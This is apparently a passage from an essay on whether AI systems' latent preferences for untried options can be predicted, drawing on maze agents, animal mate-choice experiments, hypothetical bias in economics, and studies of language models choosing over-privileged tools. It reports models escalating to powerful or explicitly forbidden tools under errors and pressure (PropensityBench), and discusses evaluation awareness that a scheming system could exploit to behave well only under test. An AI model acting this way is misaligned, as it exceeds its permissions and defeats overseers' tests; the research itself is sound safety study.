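The agent trained only on red crosses should prefer a blue cross to a red ring, because shape counts for more than colour. In the agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses, the blue diamond keeps most of its value, because the second stage barely changes the value of blue or of diamonds. The blue cross, which this agent has never seen, has a higher value than either of its training goals because it combines a feature of each. In a maze with a blue cross and a red cross, the method predicts that the agent will go to the blue one 64% of the time and the red one 29%. Someone who knew only about the second stage would have predicted the opposite preference.

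These are the method's predictions for two cases, and the method is sometimes wrong. Across all the agents, it identified the favoured object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. Counting only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects lowers the figure to 79.03%, because this brings in more pairs that the agent mostly ignored. Both figures come from the same data that Brown and Young used to estimate the weights.

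They also tested the method on training histories left out of the estimation. The average gap between predicted and observed probabilities, where 0 is a perfect prediction, was 0.153 for these histories and 0.151 for those used in the estimation, compared with 0.368 for a forecast that treated all three outcomes as equally likely. When they estimated the weights only from agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two, the gap rose to 0.185, still about half that of the equal-chances forecast.

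A version that used only the last stage of training identified the favoured object in 77.28% of pairs, instead of 87.71%. A version given both stages but not their order scored 87.10%. Order did affect the agents when their goals shared a feature, so Brown and Young acknowledge that their method may not yet fully capture this effect. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of separate contributions from its colour and shape, which may not be true of more complicated goals.

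Brown and Young held out training histories but never objects, which limits what their results show about untried options. Their method can predict how a new agent will treat green objects because other agents had already chosen among green objects in the tests. If no agent had encountered one, the weights for green would have been guesses. Developers would likewise have to guess the weights for the most dangerous options, because no agent has encountered them.

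The agents also gained no new abilities. They moved in the same four directions throughout, and only the objects they could reach changed. Half of the 24 test objects had served as goals in training, ten more had one new feature, and only two combined a new colour with a new shape. The preference for shape over colour is typical of this kind of image network. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training history. Their results make it more plausible that developers could predict latent preferences from training records, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a language model's response to money or authority.

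### Language models and unfamiliar tools

A language-model agent can use a new tool as soon as the tool's name and description appear in the text it reads. It doesn't need a new output because it writes the tool's name like any other word. Whether it chooses the tool depends on what it has learnt elsewhere about the words in the description, including words that have little to do with what the tool does.

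Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, asked two OpenAI models to pick one tool from a list. Adding several kinds of praise to a tool's description made the models pick it about 43 percentage points more often, and led them to pick some tools whose limits were too low for the job. When the descriptions were identical, the models picked the first tool on the list about 72 percentage points more often. A model's apparent preference for a new tool may therefore partly reflect the praise in its description or its place at the top of the list.

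Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models choose tools with more authority than a task needs. They created new tools for 544 scenarios, partly to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. In one scenario, the agent has to change the name of an employee's manager in a company's records. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three use broader privileges, for example to write directly to the database or to update every company directory with master credentials. All six can complete the task, but the ordinary tools return a temporary error the first time the agent calls them.

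The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but chose one in 13 more after trying one ordinary tool and in another 35 after trying two.

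Errors made an even larger difference in a follow-up study of eight models. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, counted every use of a powerful tool within five turns, including uses after the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Kimi K2.5 picked a powerful tool first in 2.6% of scenarios but eventually used one in 87.3%. If its developers had tested it only with tools that worked, they would have had little warning of what it would do when tools failed.

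This doesn't show that Kimi values authority for its own sake. An agent whose only goal is to finish its task also has a reason to try a different tool after an error, even though calling the same ordinary tool again would have worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks.

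Parkinson and colleagues tested whether agents would choose differently if each tool's description stated how much authority the tool carried. They added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to every tool. This cut the rate at which Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones from 38.4% to 19.1%. But most of the drop came from the model delaying its use of powerful tools. In one scenario, the model without labels tried one ordinary tool and then a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools and then used the same powerful one. When the researchers also told the model to use the least authority necessary and to retry ordinary tools first, it called the first tool again, which worked. With both the labels and the instruction, it completed 51.1% of all scenarios without a powerful tool, compared with 18.8% with neither.

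Small differences in a test can also change the result. Yang and colleagues reported a rate of 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% on the same scenarios. The two groups ran the model and shuffled the tools differently, and in the second study the model often called tools that didn't exist.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably stop it from using powerful tools unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after such training. Both became far more likely to refuse harmful tasks, but their rate of unnecessary use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. They then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer ordinary tools, using separate scenarios with the same design as the test. Its rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, so what it learnt carried over to unfamiliar tools of the same kind.

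## What animals and humans did when new options appeared

A language model has read about so many tools that it is hard to say how new any tool is to it. Biologists can be surer that an option is new because they can give an animal something its species has never had. They can then see whether the animal already prefers it. Such experiments test the fourth premise, that how an agent tends to respond to an untried option may differ from what its record suggests.

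### Platyfish and artificial swords

In most species of swordtail, a small freshwater fish from Mexico and Central America, males grow a long, coloured extension of the lower tail fin, called a sword. Female green swordtails prefer males with longer swords. Platyfish belong to the same genus, but the males have no swords, so nobody could tell from watching female platyfish choose mates how they would respond to a sword.

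Basolo (1990), in *Female Preference Predates the Evolution of the Sword in Swordtail Fish*, found that female platyfish preferred males of their own species with artificial swords. Basolo (1996), *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference*, describes the design. Females chose between two males with extensions attached to their tails. One extension was yellow with black stripes, like a real sword. The other was transparent and equally long, so that the surgery and the extra drag affected both males. All six females of one platyfish species preferred the male with the visible sword, as did all six of a second species. Six females choosing at random would all choose the same male only about 3% of the time.

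These females had a latent preference for swords, and biologists disagree about where it came from. Platyfish may never have had swords, or their male ancestors may have had swords and lost them while the females kept a preference that had formed when swords were common. In the second case, the females would resemble Brown and Young's maze agents, which still favoured blue diamonds after training had switched to red crosses. Only the first case would show that a preference can exist for an option that was never available.

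In 1990 the accepted family tree favoured the first history. Four years later, a tree based on three genes placed the platyfish among the swordtails, which suggested that platyfish had lost their swords. Basolo responded by testing *Priapella olmecae*, from a neighbouring genus in which no species has a sword. Thirteen of 14 females preferred the male with the artificial sword. In another test, 12 females each met one male, and females spent more time in courtship when the male had a longer sword (a correlation of 0.9).

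Later genetic studies mostly support the view that platyfish lost their swords. Kang, Schartl and colleagues (2013), in *Comprehensive phylogenetic analysis of all species of swordtails and platies*, compared DNA from all 26 known species. Using a statistical model, they estimated a likelihood of at least 92% that the common ancestor of the genus had a sword, however they defined a sword. A simpler method, which looks for the history with the fewest changes, gave ambiguous results. Du, Ricci and colleagues (2024), in *Phylogenomic analyses of all species of swordtail fishes (genus Xiphophorus)*, also concluded from whole genomes that the sword is older than the platyfish. They call this incompatible with the idea that the preference came before the sword.

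That last step doesn't follow, because the sword can be older than the platyfish and still younger than the preference, if the preference goes back to an ancestor that the whole genus shares with *Priapella*. Kang and colleagues accept that the *Priapella* result supports Basolo's view. The main alternative is that the two lineages evolved similar preferences separately, which Basolo considers less likely because the preference would have had to evolve twice instead of once.

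However, Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, found that females of another swordless species, *Heterandria bimaculata*, preferred males without swords. Kang and colleagues place *Heterandria* alongside *Priapella* among the closest relatives of the swordtails, so it is less clear what the common ancestor preferred. The result also suggests that choices about untried options are hard to predict from past behavior, since two related species that had never chosen a sword made opposite choices when the option appeared.

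### Crests, leg bands and bells

A preference is less likely to be left over from an ancestor that had the trait if no related species has the trait either. In *A Taste for the Beautiful*, Burley and Symanski (1998) put artificial crests on some birds of two Australian grassfinch species, which belong to a group of about 120 species that all lack crests. Birds of both species preferred members of the opposite sex with white crests, and the preference had not weakened after 12 weeks, the length of the longest experiment. A passing interest in novelty would probably have faded by then.

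The birds did not prefer the other crest colours that researchers tried. *Sex-Specific Audience Effect in the Context of Mate Choice in Zebra Finches* cites similar results for zebra finches, which showed no latent preference for mates with a red or blue feather on the forehead. So the finches did not simply like anything new. Someone who had tested only red and blue might have concluded that they had no latent preferences about head ornaments.

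Burley had also found such preferences by accident. Researchers had put coloured leg bands on zebra finches in aviaries only to tell the birds apart. According to Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* (2017), an excerpt from a book by the zoologist Michael Ryan, females preferred males with red bands and avoided those with light blue or light green ones.

Researchers have also tested many new traits within a single species. Jim Gould and his colleagues ran 29 experiments with models of male mosquitofish, which are plain in nature. They stretched the models' tails, added swords, and made the fish black, white or speckled. Females preferred the altered male in almost every comparison. Ryan's group ran 31 experiments on túngara frogs, whose males can attract females by adding a short "chuck" to their call. The researchers replaced the chuck with white noise, the calls of other species, and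 the sounds of bells and whistles. Females found many of these sounds attractive.

### When the new option is harmful

Ryan writes that there are few, if any, known cases in which acting on a hidden mate preference, such as one for a sword or a crest, is harmful overall. He and a colleague reviewed hundreds of cases in which males evolved traits that exploit such preferences, and in most of them the preference seemed to help females find a mate faster. But this sample leaves out many of the options that could do harm, because it contains only traits that evolved on real males of the right species, and a female who chose one of those males still got a mate.

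Animals also respond to some new objects that offer them no benefit. Around 1950 the biologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gull chicks, which beg for food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Biologists call an object like the rod a *supernormal stimulus* because it provokes a stronger response than the natural object does.

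Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described a more harmful example in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983). Males of a large Australian jewel beetle search for females, which are brown, shiny and dimpled. Some Australian beer bottles were also brown and shiny, with small bumps in the glass. Gwynne and Rentz found males trying to mate with discarded bottles, and more arrived when the researchers put out bottles. The males stayed on the glass, and ants attacked one of them there.

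This is an *evolutionary mismatch*. Males that approached large, shiny, brown things left more offspring, because in their surroundings those things were females. Selection could not remove a tendency to mount bottles before bottles existed. The ticket-closing agent from the worked example has the same problem, since closing a ticket coincided with helping a customer only until the agent could close tickets without reading them.

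Sometimes another species supplies the new object, as when certain orchids get male bees to try to mate with their flowers. Ryan argues that the males' eagerness still benefits them, because females are so scarce that a choosier male would miss real ones. An agent's latent preferences can likewise give other parties a reason to create options that exploit them. Tool sellers, for example, could use the kind of praise that swayed the models in Wang's experiment.

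The beetle may have no preference for bottles and only mistake them for females. That makes little difference when predicting what the beetle will do, but it matters more for an AI system that understands its situation, because we might hope such a system would notice the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore rely on human examples, in which people know what they are doing.

### Contraception, sweeteners and ice cream

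In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare natural selection to training. Selection in effect scored our ancestors on one thing, roughly how many copies of their genes they passed on. It produced people who want sex, sweet food, fat and many other things, rather than people who want to pass on as many copies as possible. When options were few, pursuing these things usually led to surviving children. Then people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. Most people who use them know why we evolved to enjoy sex and sweetness, but knowing this doesn't make them want to stop.

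The analogy is meant to support three claims:

- Selecting hard for one outcome can produce an agent that wants other things.
- The difference may show only when the agent gets new options, including ones it invents.
- Someone who knew the outcome and the original surroundings could not have predicted which new things the agent would favour.

Contraception and sweeteners are good evidence for the first two claims, since one real case is enough to show that something can happen. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and conclude that a powerful AI will almost certainly not want what its developers intended. That conclusion relies heavily on the third claim, which they illustrate with ice cream.

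Our ancestors had honey and animal fat, which in equal parts make a mixture of about 41% sugar and 50% fat. Ice cream is only about 20% sugar and 10% fat. A critic used this comparison to refute Yudkowsky's earlier claim that nothing in our ancestors' surroundings combined as much sugar, fat and salt as ice cream does. Yudkowsky conceded the point but said that it made the analogy more meaningful, because if people prefer ice cream to something richer, their taste depends on details, such as its being cold, that nobody would have guessed.

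The book imagines an alien who studies early humans and predicts that their descendants will love bear fat with honey and salt flakes. The reply is reasonable, but it changes what the example is evidence for. In the first version, people seek an exaggerated form of what they evolved to want, which is fairly predictable, while in the second they choose something else over the exaggerated form. The example is weak evidence for the argument if either outcome would have supported it.

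### Tasting the bear fat

After the book came out, one reader made the snack and served it alongside ice cream. Six people rated both out of ten:

| Taster | Bear fat, honey and salt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |

Six volunteers gave the ice cream and the bear fat the same average rating, 8.5. Three preferred the ice cream and two the bear fat, so the alien's prediction was not absurd. Yudkowsky replied that the bear-fat snack is not a popular treat in supermarkets, and he suspected that some of his admirers were determined to prove him wrong. The result is weak evidence, because there were only six volunteers and they knew what they were eating.

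His point about supermarkets is weaker than it looks. Bears are wild animals whose meat can carry parasites, while cows are easy to keep. If no shop sells bear fat, shoppers who buy ice cream reveal nothing about whether they would like bear fat. The alien may have predicted people's tastes fairly well and been wrong only about which foods would be cheap to produce.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent looks predictable while its options are limited and pursues something strange once they widen. One commenter noticed that the example would show the opposite if people actually like the bear fat more and eat ice cream only for practical reasons. As they became richer and more capable, they would switch to the bear fat, as theory predicted, so they would become more predictable as their options grew.

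The same commenter thought the core argument survives, because bear fat is surely not the best possible food either, and people who could design any food or alter their own taste buds might choose something much stranger. This forecast may be true, but it is about options nobody has had, so it can't serve as evidence that such forecasts are correct. Another commenter doubted that people who care about natural food would accept designed food or altered taste buds. Others described losing their taste for sweets after eating too many and feeling ill, so even a strong evolved taste can change with experience.

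### Does training work like evolution?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison between evolution and AI training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues that genes shape a person's values indirectly, by building a brain with certain learning rules and built-in rewards. The person then learns most of her values during her life. Training an AI system, by contrast, directly adjusts the weights that produce its behaviour.

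According to Pope, people in a modern city are more like a second model, built to the same design and trained from scratch on different data, than like a model that trained in one environment and now works in another. A woman who craves ice cream has eaten it and found it rewarding. Developers who don't want a system to value something should therefore avoid rewarding the system for it.

This is a strong objection to using ice cream as an example of a latent preference. Experience with ice cream created at least part of her craving. Some of the preference comes earlier, since newborns respond with pleasure to sugar before they have learnt anything about food. But that built-in part is a liking for sweetness, which is much easier to predict than a liking for ice cream.

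The objection is weaker for the fish and the finches, because the platyfish had no swords to learn from and the finches had no crests. An AI system is in a similar position if its weights stay fixed when an administrator grants it a new permission, because no reward for using that permission has shaped them. If developers keep training the system after that, it becomes more like the woman with the ice cream, and Pope's advice about rewards applies.

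Direct access to the weights does not remove the underlying problem either. Developers trained the CoinRun agent by adjusting its weights, and its goal still misgeneralised. But developers have advantages over natural selection, which could not prepare beetles for bottles. Developers can foresee some new options, add examples of them to the training and start again if the results are bad.

### How often do latent preferences diverge?

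The contraception and beer bottle examples are memorable because they went badly, at least for reproduction, but a fair count would also include tendencies that carried over well. People fear heights on the top floor of a skyscraper, and most still look after their children in cities unlike the places where humans evolved. Even contraception is a mixed case, because birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, but about eight times as many people are alive now as in 1800.

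Defenders of the analogy can rightly answer that one serious divergence may be enough to matter if the agent is powerful. That makes the frequency of divergence more important, since developers need to know how likely a serious one is.

The animal experiments are a better guide than the anecdotes to how common latent preferences are, because some researchers tried many traits and reported the failures too. Their results range from mosquitofish, which preferred almost every alteration, to zebra finches, which were indifferent to red and blue feathers, so no single rate describes them. The researchers also mostly tried conspicuous traits, which may be unusually attractive. And they counted preferences for something new, while the fourth premise is most worrying when the preference is for something harmful.

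A latent preference may be a response to a familiar feature that turns up in an unfamiliar place. Nautilus reports a proposal that female guppies like orange males because guppies eat orange fruit, so a taste that helps them find food also affects their choice of mate. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, looked for a similar link between hunger and an interest in white dots across 12 species from the same family as grassfinches. Thorstad expects AI systems to generalise from familiar features too, though he thinks this will usually keep them well behaved.

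Simulations suggest that artificial networks can acquire such biases too. Basolo describes work by Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak, who modelled how animals recognise visual patterns. Their networks sometimes responded more strongly to patterns they had never encountered than to the ones selection had favoured. These networks were far simpler than a language model, so they don't show which biases training on text would produce, or whether any would concern money or authority.

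In one case, researchers could explain a latent preference by examining the animal's ears. The ears of the túngara frog and a related species are both most sensitive to sounds at about 2,200 hertz. Male túngara frogs make a sound called a chuck that matches this sensitivity, but males of the related species make no sound at that frequency. Anyone who knew this could have predicted that females of the related species would like a chuck, and the females did like it when researchers added an artificial one to the males' calls. In 1996 Basolo knew of no other case in which biologists had clearly traced a preference for a new trait to a particular sense organ.

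## Why hypothetical choices differ from choices with real stakes

Biologists predicted one latent preference by examining a frog's ears, but with people it is easier to ask. An employer could ask a clerk what he would do with the key to the safe, and developers can describe an option to an AI system long before they would be willing to provide it. Economists have relied on such questions for decades because governments want to know how much people value things they can't buy, such as clean air or a wild river. The answers often differ from what people do when the consequences are real, a difference economists call *hypothetical bias*.

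### What people say they would pay

Researchers measure the bias by asking people what they would pay for something, then selling it for real and comparing the two amounts. Early studies found that people overstated what they would pay for hunting permits but not for pints of strawberries. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average. The factor depended on the method of asking, whether the good was public or private, and whether people were asked what they would pay to get it or what they would accept to give it up.

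*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) found a weakness in these data. Only eight of the ratios came from questions about giving something up, and a single study had supplied two of them, both at least 17 times the average of the rest. That study had also used one method for the hypothetical answers and another for the real payments. Murphy and colleagues kept only studies that asked what people would pay and used the same method for hypothetical and real payments, which left 28 studies and 83 comparisons. The mean ratio of stated to actual payment was 2.60, but the median was 1.35. In half of the comparisons, people overstated by about a third or less, while a few extreme cases, one with a ratio of 25, pulled up the mean.

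Later estimates fall in the same range. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports overstatement by a factor of two, based on 462 observations from 87 studies. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* reports an average bias of only 21%. This figure may be smaller because people have often bought similar products before and can draw on that experience.

The bias also seems to grow with the amount. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, the predicted ratio is 1.84 when people say they would pay $7.18 and 2.59 when they say $26.55. Elsewhere the paper gives ratios of about 1 for $10 and 2 for $32.50, so the direction is more reliable than the numbers. Part of the pattern may be a statistical artifact, because more exaggeration in a study itself raises the stated amount. But the consumer-goods analysis also found more bias for more valuable products.

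People exaggerated less when asked to choose between options, or to say yes or no to a price, than when asked to name an amount. Murphy and colleagues suggest that choosing makes people think about the alternatives, and that some choice formats let them say they are unsure. The bias was larger in experiments with students, but nearly all of these took place in groups, so the data can't show whether using students or testing in groups mattered.

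### Correcting the answers

To reduce the bias, economists may remind people of their budgets before they answer or read them a "cheap talk" script, which warns that people tend to overstate what they would pay. To adjust for it afterwards, they may ask how certain each person is and count only the confident answers, or use a laboratory experiment with real money to work out how much to scale the answers down.

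Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence that these methods work. In one version of their analysis, studies that used a correction had ratios about a quarter lower than studies that didn't. When the researchers replaced the variable for student participants with one for group settings, the reduction fell to about a tenth, which they could not distinguish from no effect.

A simpler rule, associated with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is to divide stated values by two. For a good with the median ratio of 1.35, the result is about a third below what people actually pay. For the good with a ratio of 25, it is still more than twelve times what they pay. A fixed correction works only if the bias is roughly constant, and checking that requires selling the good, or something like it, for real. Developers can't run the equivalent test with an option that is too dangerous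 to offer.

### Electric shocks for money

Questions about harming others are closer to what AI developers want to know. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave people £20 and told them that another volunteer was about to receive 20 painful electric shocks. Participants could spend up to £1 to weaken each shock, and the full £1 cancelled it. The computer would then multiply the money they had left by a random number, for a possible payout of £200.

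The 20 people who faced this choice in the laboratory all kept some of the money, £12.52 on average. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the choice, said they would keep £1.53 on average, and just 7% said they would keep any. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less when the choice was real.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of real stakes, because the two groups had different options. People in the laboratory had twenty chances to compromise, for example by paying 40p to make a shock milder. People given the written version were told that money could make the shocks weaker, but were finally asked whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The published mean and spread are exactly what would result if two of the 26 people had said they would keep everything and the other 24 had said they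 would keep nothing.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more like the real one in steps. One group read a longer description, and another made all 20 decisions at a computer. A third also met the other volunteer and felt a sample shock, but knew that the money and the shocks were imaginary. People kept more money at each step, and the third group kept about as much as those who had played for real. With only 15 people in that group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that much of the original gap came from how little the short description told people, and less of it from the stakes being imaginary.

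More detail doesn't always make hypothetical answers a better guide to real ones, however. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* reports an experiment with a game show in which people judged whether someone should press a button. In the real game, more people approved if the target was a player than if it was an audience member. Answers about an imaginary runaway train had shown the same pattern, but answers about a written version of the game show had shown the opposite. The paper suggests that being in the situation puts people in an emotional state they can't anticipate when reading about it.

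### The mice

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, studied a choice that offered no personal gain. Students entered a room with two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told them that the five mice would get a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the students pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Of the 192 students who faced this choice, 16% left the button alone. Among 83 other students who only read about it, 34% said they would leave it alone.

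No mouse received a shock. FeldmanHall and colleagues also deceived their participants, who believed that recordings of the other volunteer were live. So it was enough for people to believe that the harm was real. Many of the students doubted that the mice would be shocked. On average they said they had been 55% sure that no shock would come, though only 12 had been certain. Accounting for these doubts didn't change the results.

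The two rates show how far one group's answers were from another group's conduct, but an employer also wants to know whether a person's answer predicts what that person will do. The students who faced the real choice had earlier judged ten imaginary dilemmas, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that these judgements did not predict who would press the button. Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*. They used the difference between each student's ratings of the two options in every dilemma, because pressing the button is a choice between two options. They found no strong evidence for or against a link between the students' judgements and their decisions about the button.

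A larger experiment supports a weak link between hypothetical and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people chose between letting two volunteers receive real electric shocks and shocking a third volunteer instead. Their answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately" predicted what they did, although Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Each person faced the choice twice, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds that the first decision did not help predict the second. Even a real choice can poorly predict the next one if the first has changed the situation.

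### What "revealed" means for a language model

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for a similar gap in language models. They asked models to choose between two general principles, using ten wordings of each question, and then gave them short scenarios in which each answer matched one of the principles. They calculated the deviation as the difference between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed it. Across 23 questions, the deviation averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that always endorsed a principle but followed it in 63% of scenarios would score 0.37.

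Some of these deviations are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. As the controller of a car, it swerved into one pedestrian to spare five but refused to swerve into two. Someone could reasonably hold both views. Another question was whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, while in the scenarios the model had to choose a partner itself, as "Peter" or "Kate". The first answer is a belief about other people, so a mismatch between it and the model's choice is weak evidence about the model's own preferences.

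Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much such answers matter. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in 3,000 written dilemmas. They ranked each model's values from each set of answers and measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

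When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its answers to abstract questions and its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions. Those answers removed the comparisons on which it had only a weak preference, and the strong preferences that remained predicted its choices in the dilemmas better. But when models could give neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they were neutral so often that few choices remained to rank.

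The result depends on whether the model is allowed to decline to choose, as with GPT-4o's comparisons of lives. An office agent that finds a password can usually ignore it or ask someone, so a test that allows only "use it" or "delete it" would poorly predict what the agent does.

Both papers call a choice in a written dilemma a *revealed* preference, which stretches the economists' term. Samuelson's shopper paid for her tea and drank it, whereas nothing happens to a model or anyone else when it answers "swerve". The stated principles and the choices being compared are both hypothetical, much like FeldmanHall and colleagues' short and long descriptions. A small gap would show that a model's principles match its answers about particular cases, but both could still differ from what it does with a real account. Tests with simulated tools, such as PropensityBench, come closer, but they work only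 to the extent that the model responds to simulated tools as it would to real ones.

### When a model takes the scene for a test or a story

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is testing it. A system planning a treacherous turn would use this awareness to decide when to behave well. But it can also change a model's behavior without any plan or deceit, because the model may respond differently to text that reads like a test than to a record of ordinary work.

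Suppose an AI agent doing office work finds a file of passwords next to a memo saying that the security team is away until Monday. The model has learnt from many stories in which such a detail leads to a break-in, so it may use a password because that is how the story would go. If the scene looks more like a safety exercise, it may leave the file alone because that is the expected answer. It isn't hiding anything in either case. People also act to fit a fictional setting, and someone who steals dozens of cars in a video game may never have considered stealing a real one.

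In one respect, language models should be easier to test than people. A person reading about giving someone a shock is in a different state from a person about to give one, whereas a model receives both real and simulated options as input. If the two inputs were identical, the model would give each response with the same probability. The bias therefore has to come from differences between the inputs, which developers can try to remove. This is hard for the options that matter most. For example, a convincing simulation of control over a company's finances might need months of plausible records, and colleagues and banks that reply sensibly to whatever the agent does.

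Suppose a model treats the scenario as unreal in a share *a* of test runs. If it misuses an option at rate *u* in those runs and at rate *r* in the others, the overall rate in the test is *au* + (1 − *a*)*r*. Developers want to know *r*. If *a* is 40% and the overall rate is 3%, *r* could be anything from 0 to 5%. If *a* is 95% and the overall rate is 1%, *r* could be as high as 20%.

Developers could estimate *r* using only runs in which the model seems to take the scene as real. They can exclude runs where the model's written reasoning mentions a test, but the model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them. The remaining runs may also have the dullest scenes and the smallest temptations.

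A test can still be informative when its subjects suspect it isn't real. Participants in the most realistic imaginary version of FeldmanHall and colleagues' experiment knew that nothing was at stake, yet they kept about as much money as those who believed the shocks were real. It would be risky to assume the same of a language model, because its training may have rewarded particular behaviour in situations that look like tests.

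### Which way the error goes

In most of the human studies, people's answers made them look better than their conduct did. They said they would pay more for public goods, and keep less money at someone else's expense, than they actually did. If language models resemble people in this, their answers will make them seem safer than they are. One reason to expect this is that developers train models to give answers that people approve of.

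A simulated test can make a model look worse, as well as better, than it would be in real work. A model that treats the test as fiction may steal in the story when it would not steal at work, and a scenario may leave out the option of asking a person, which the model might have in a real job. But a model could also mistake real work for a story, in which case the test would have been an accurate warning. The direction of error therefore isn't known in general, and it may differ between two scenarios given to the same model.

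Developers can measure the difference between hypothetical and real choices when little money is at stake. They could ask an agent whether it would spend fifty dollars without approval, let it do so in a simulation, and then give it a real account with fifty dollars in it. This would show how far its stated and simulated choices were from its real one. Applying the same correction to a million dollars would be less safe, since people's answers about what they would pay seem to become less accurate as the sums grow.

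## What AI systems did when given simulated or real access to new options

Researchers have given AI systems simulated options much larger than fifty dollars, and in July 2026 some AI agents gained real access that nobody had meant them to have. These cases help test two premises of the argument: that AI systems have mostly not had the options that matter most for safety, and that a system's tendencies toward those options may differ from what its record suggests.

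A harmful choice doesn't by itself reveal a taste for harm or power. Suppose an office agent finds a password and uses it to enter another company's system. There are at least four possible explanations, and they make different predictions:

- The agent may have a latent preference for wider access. It would then use the password even if its task didn't require it.
- It may only be pursuing its assigned task. It would then ignore the password if an ordinary method worked.
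- It may have misread its permissions, in which case a clear rule would stop it.
- It may have learnt a habit of gaming tests, because training rewarded high scores however it got them. It would then do this mainly where it expects a score.

More than one of these can be true at once. A habit of gaming tests is itself a disposition, and a new option may lead a system to game tests in a way nobody has seen.

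### Simulated tools and rising pressure

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models simulated tools for doing things they could not do unaided. Using these tools has no effect outside the test, so researchers can offer options that would be too dangerous to provide for real. The 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and "self-proliferation", which includes an agent copying itself, gathering resources or dominating other agents.

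In each scenario the agent has a job, a task and two tools that are supposed to complete the task. The safe tool requires information that the agent must collect first, while the harmful one requires nothing. In the system prompt, the researchers forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time. The researchers tell the agent that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so that the agent doesn't try to correct its request.

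If the agent has not used the harmful tool, it receives up to twelve messages, each more pressing than the last. The early ones come from automated systems and the later ones from executives or board members. The messages use six kinds of pressure: deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's own operation, offers of more power, and hints that nobody is checking. Running every scenario with each kind of pressure makes 5,874 tasks. An agent can give up at any point, but the next message still arrives. A model's score is the percentage of tasks in which it used the harmful tool at least once, averaged over the four areas.

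| Model | Before any pressure (%) | By the end of the pressure (%) | Same, with a harmless name for the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

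Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked almost the same before the pressure began and very different by the end. The first column alone gives no reason to trust one model more than the other. This supports the fourth premise, at least for simulated options.

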